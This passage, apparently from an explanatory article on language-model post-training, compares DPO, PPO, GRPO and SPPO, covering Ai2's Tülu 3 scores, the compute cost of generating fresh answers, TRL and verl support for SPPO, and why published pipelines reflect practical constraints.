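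Generating fresh answers takes a lot of compute, however. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ai2 used about five times as much compute to generate answers as to train on them. Fixed preference pairs avoid this extra compute, which may help explain why Ai2 kept a DPO stage.

None of these developers justifies the move with evidence that repeated rounds of preference pairs had failed. When Ai2 compared methods for Tülu 3, its best DPO variant averaged 57.3, its best PPO run 55.5 and the starting model 55.7, though Ai2 had not tuned the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO with fresh answers scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval. The move may have more to do with the growing importance of mathematics, coding and tool use than with any weakness of preference pairs in chat.

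### Software support and undisclosed methods

SPPO remains easy to try because Hugging Face's TRL includes a variant of its loss and verl offers a community recipe with a script for running it. This does not show that any developer has used it for a released model. Snorkel's public Mistral model was trained in rounds on its own responses, labelled by an external reward model, but it was a small demonstration compared with Qwen2 or Llama 3.

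Companies that keep their models' weights private usually publish much less about training, so some may use self-play rounds without disclosing it. The published pipelines reflect practical constraints as well as test results. For example, Ai2 chose delta learning for its reasoning model partly because too few open reasoning models existed to supply the varied answers its older labelling method needed.
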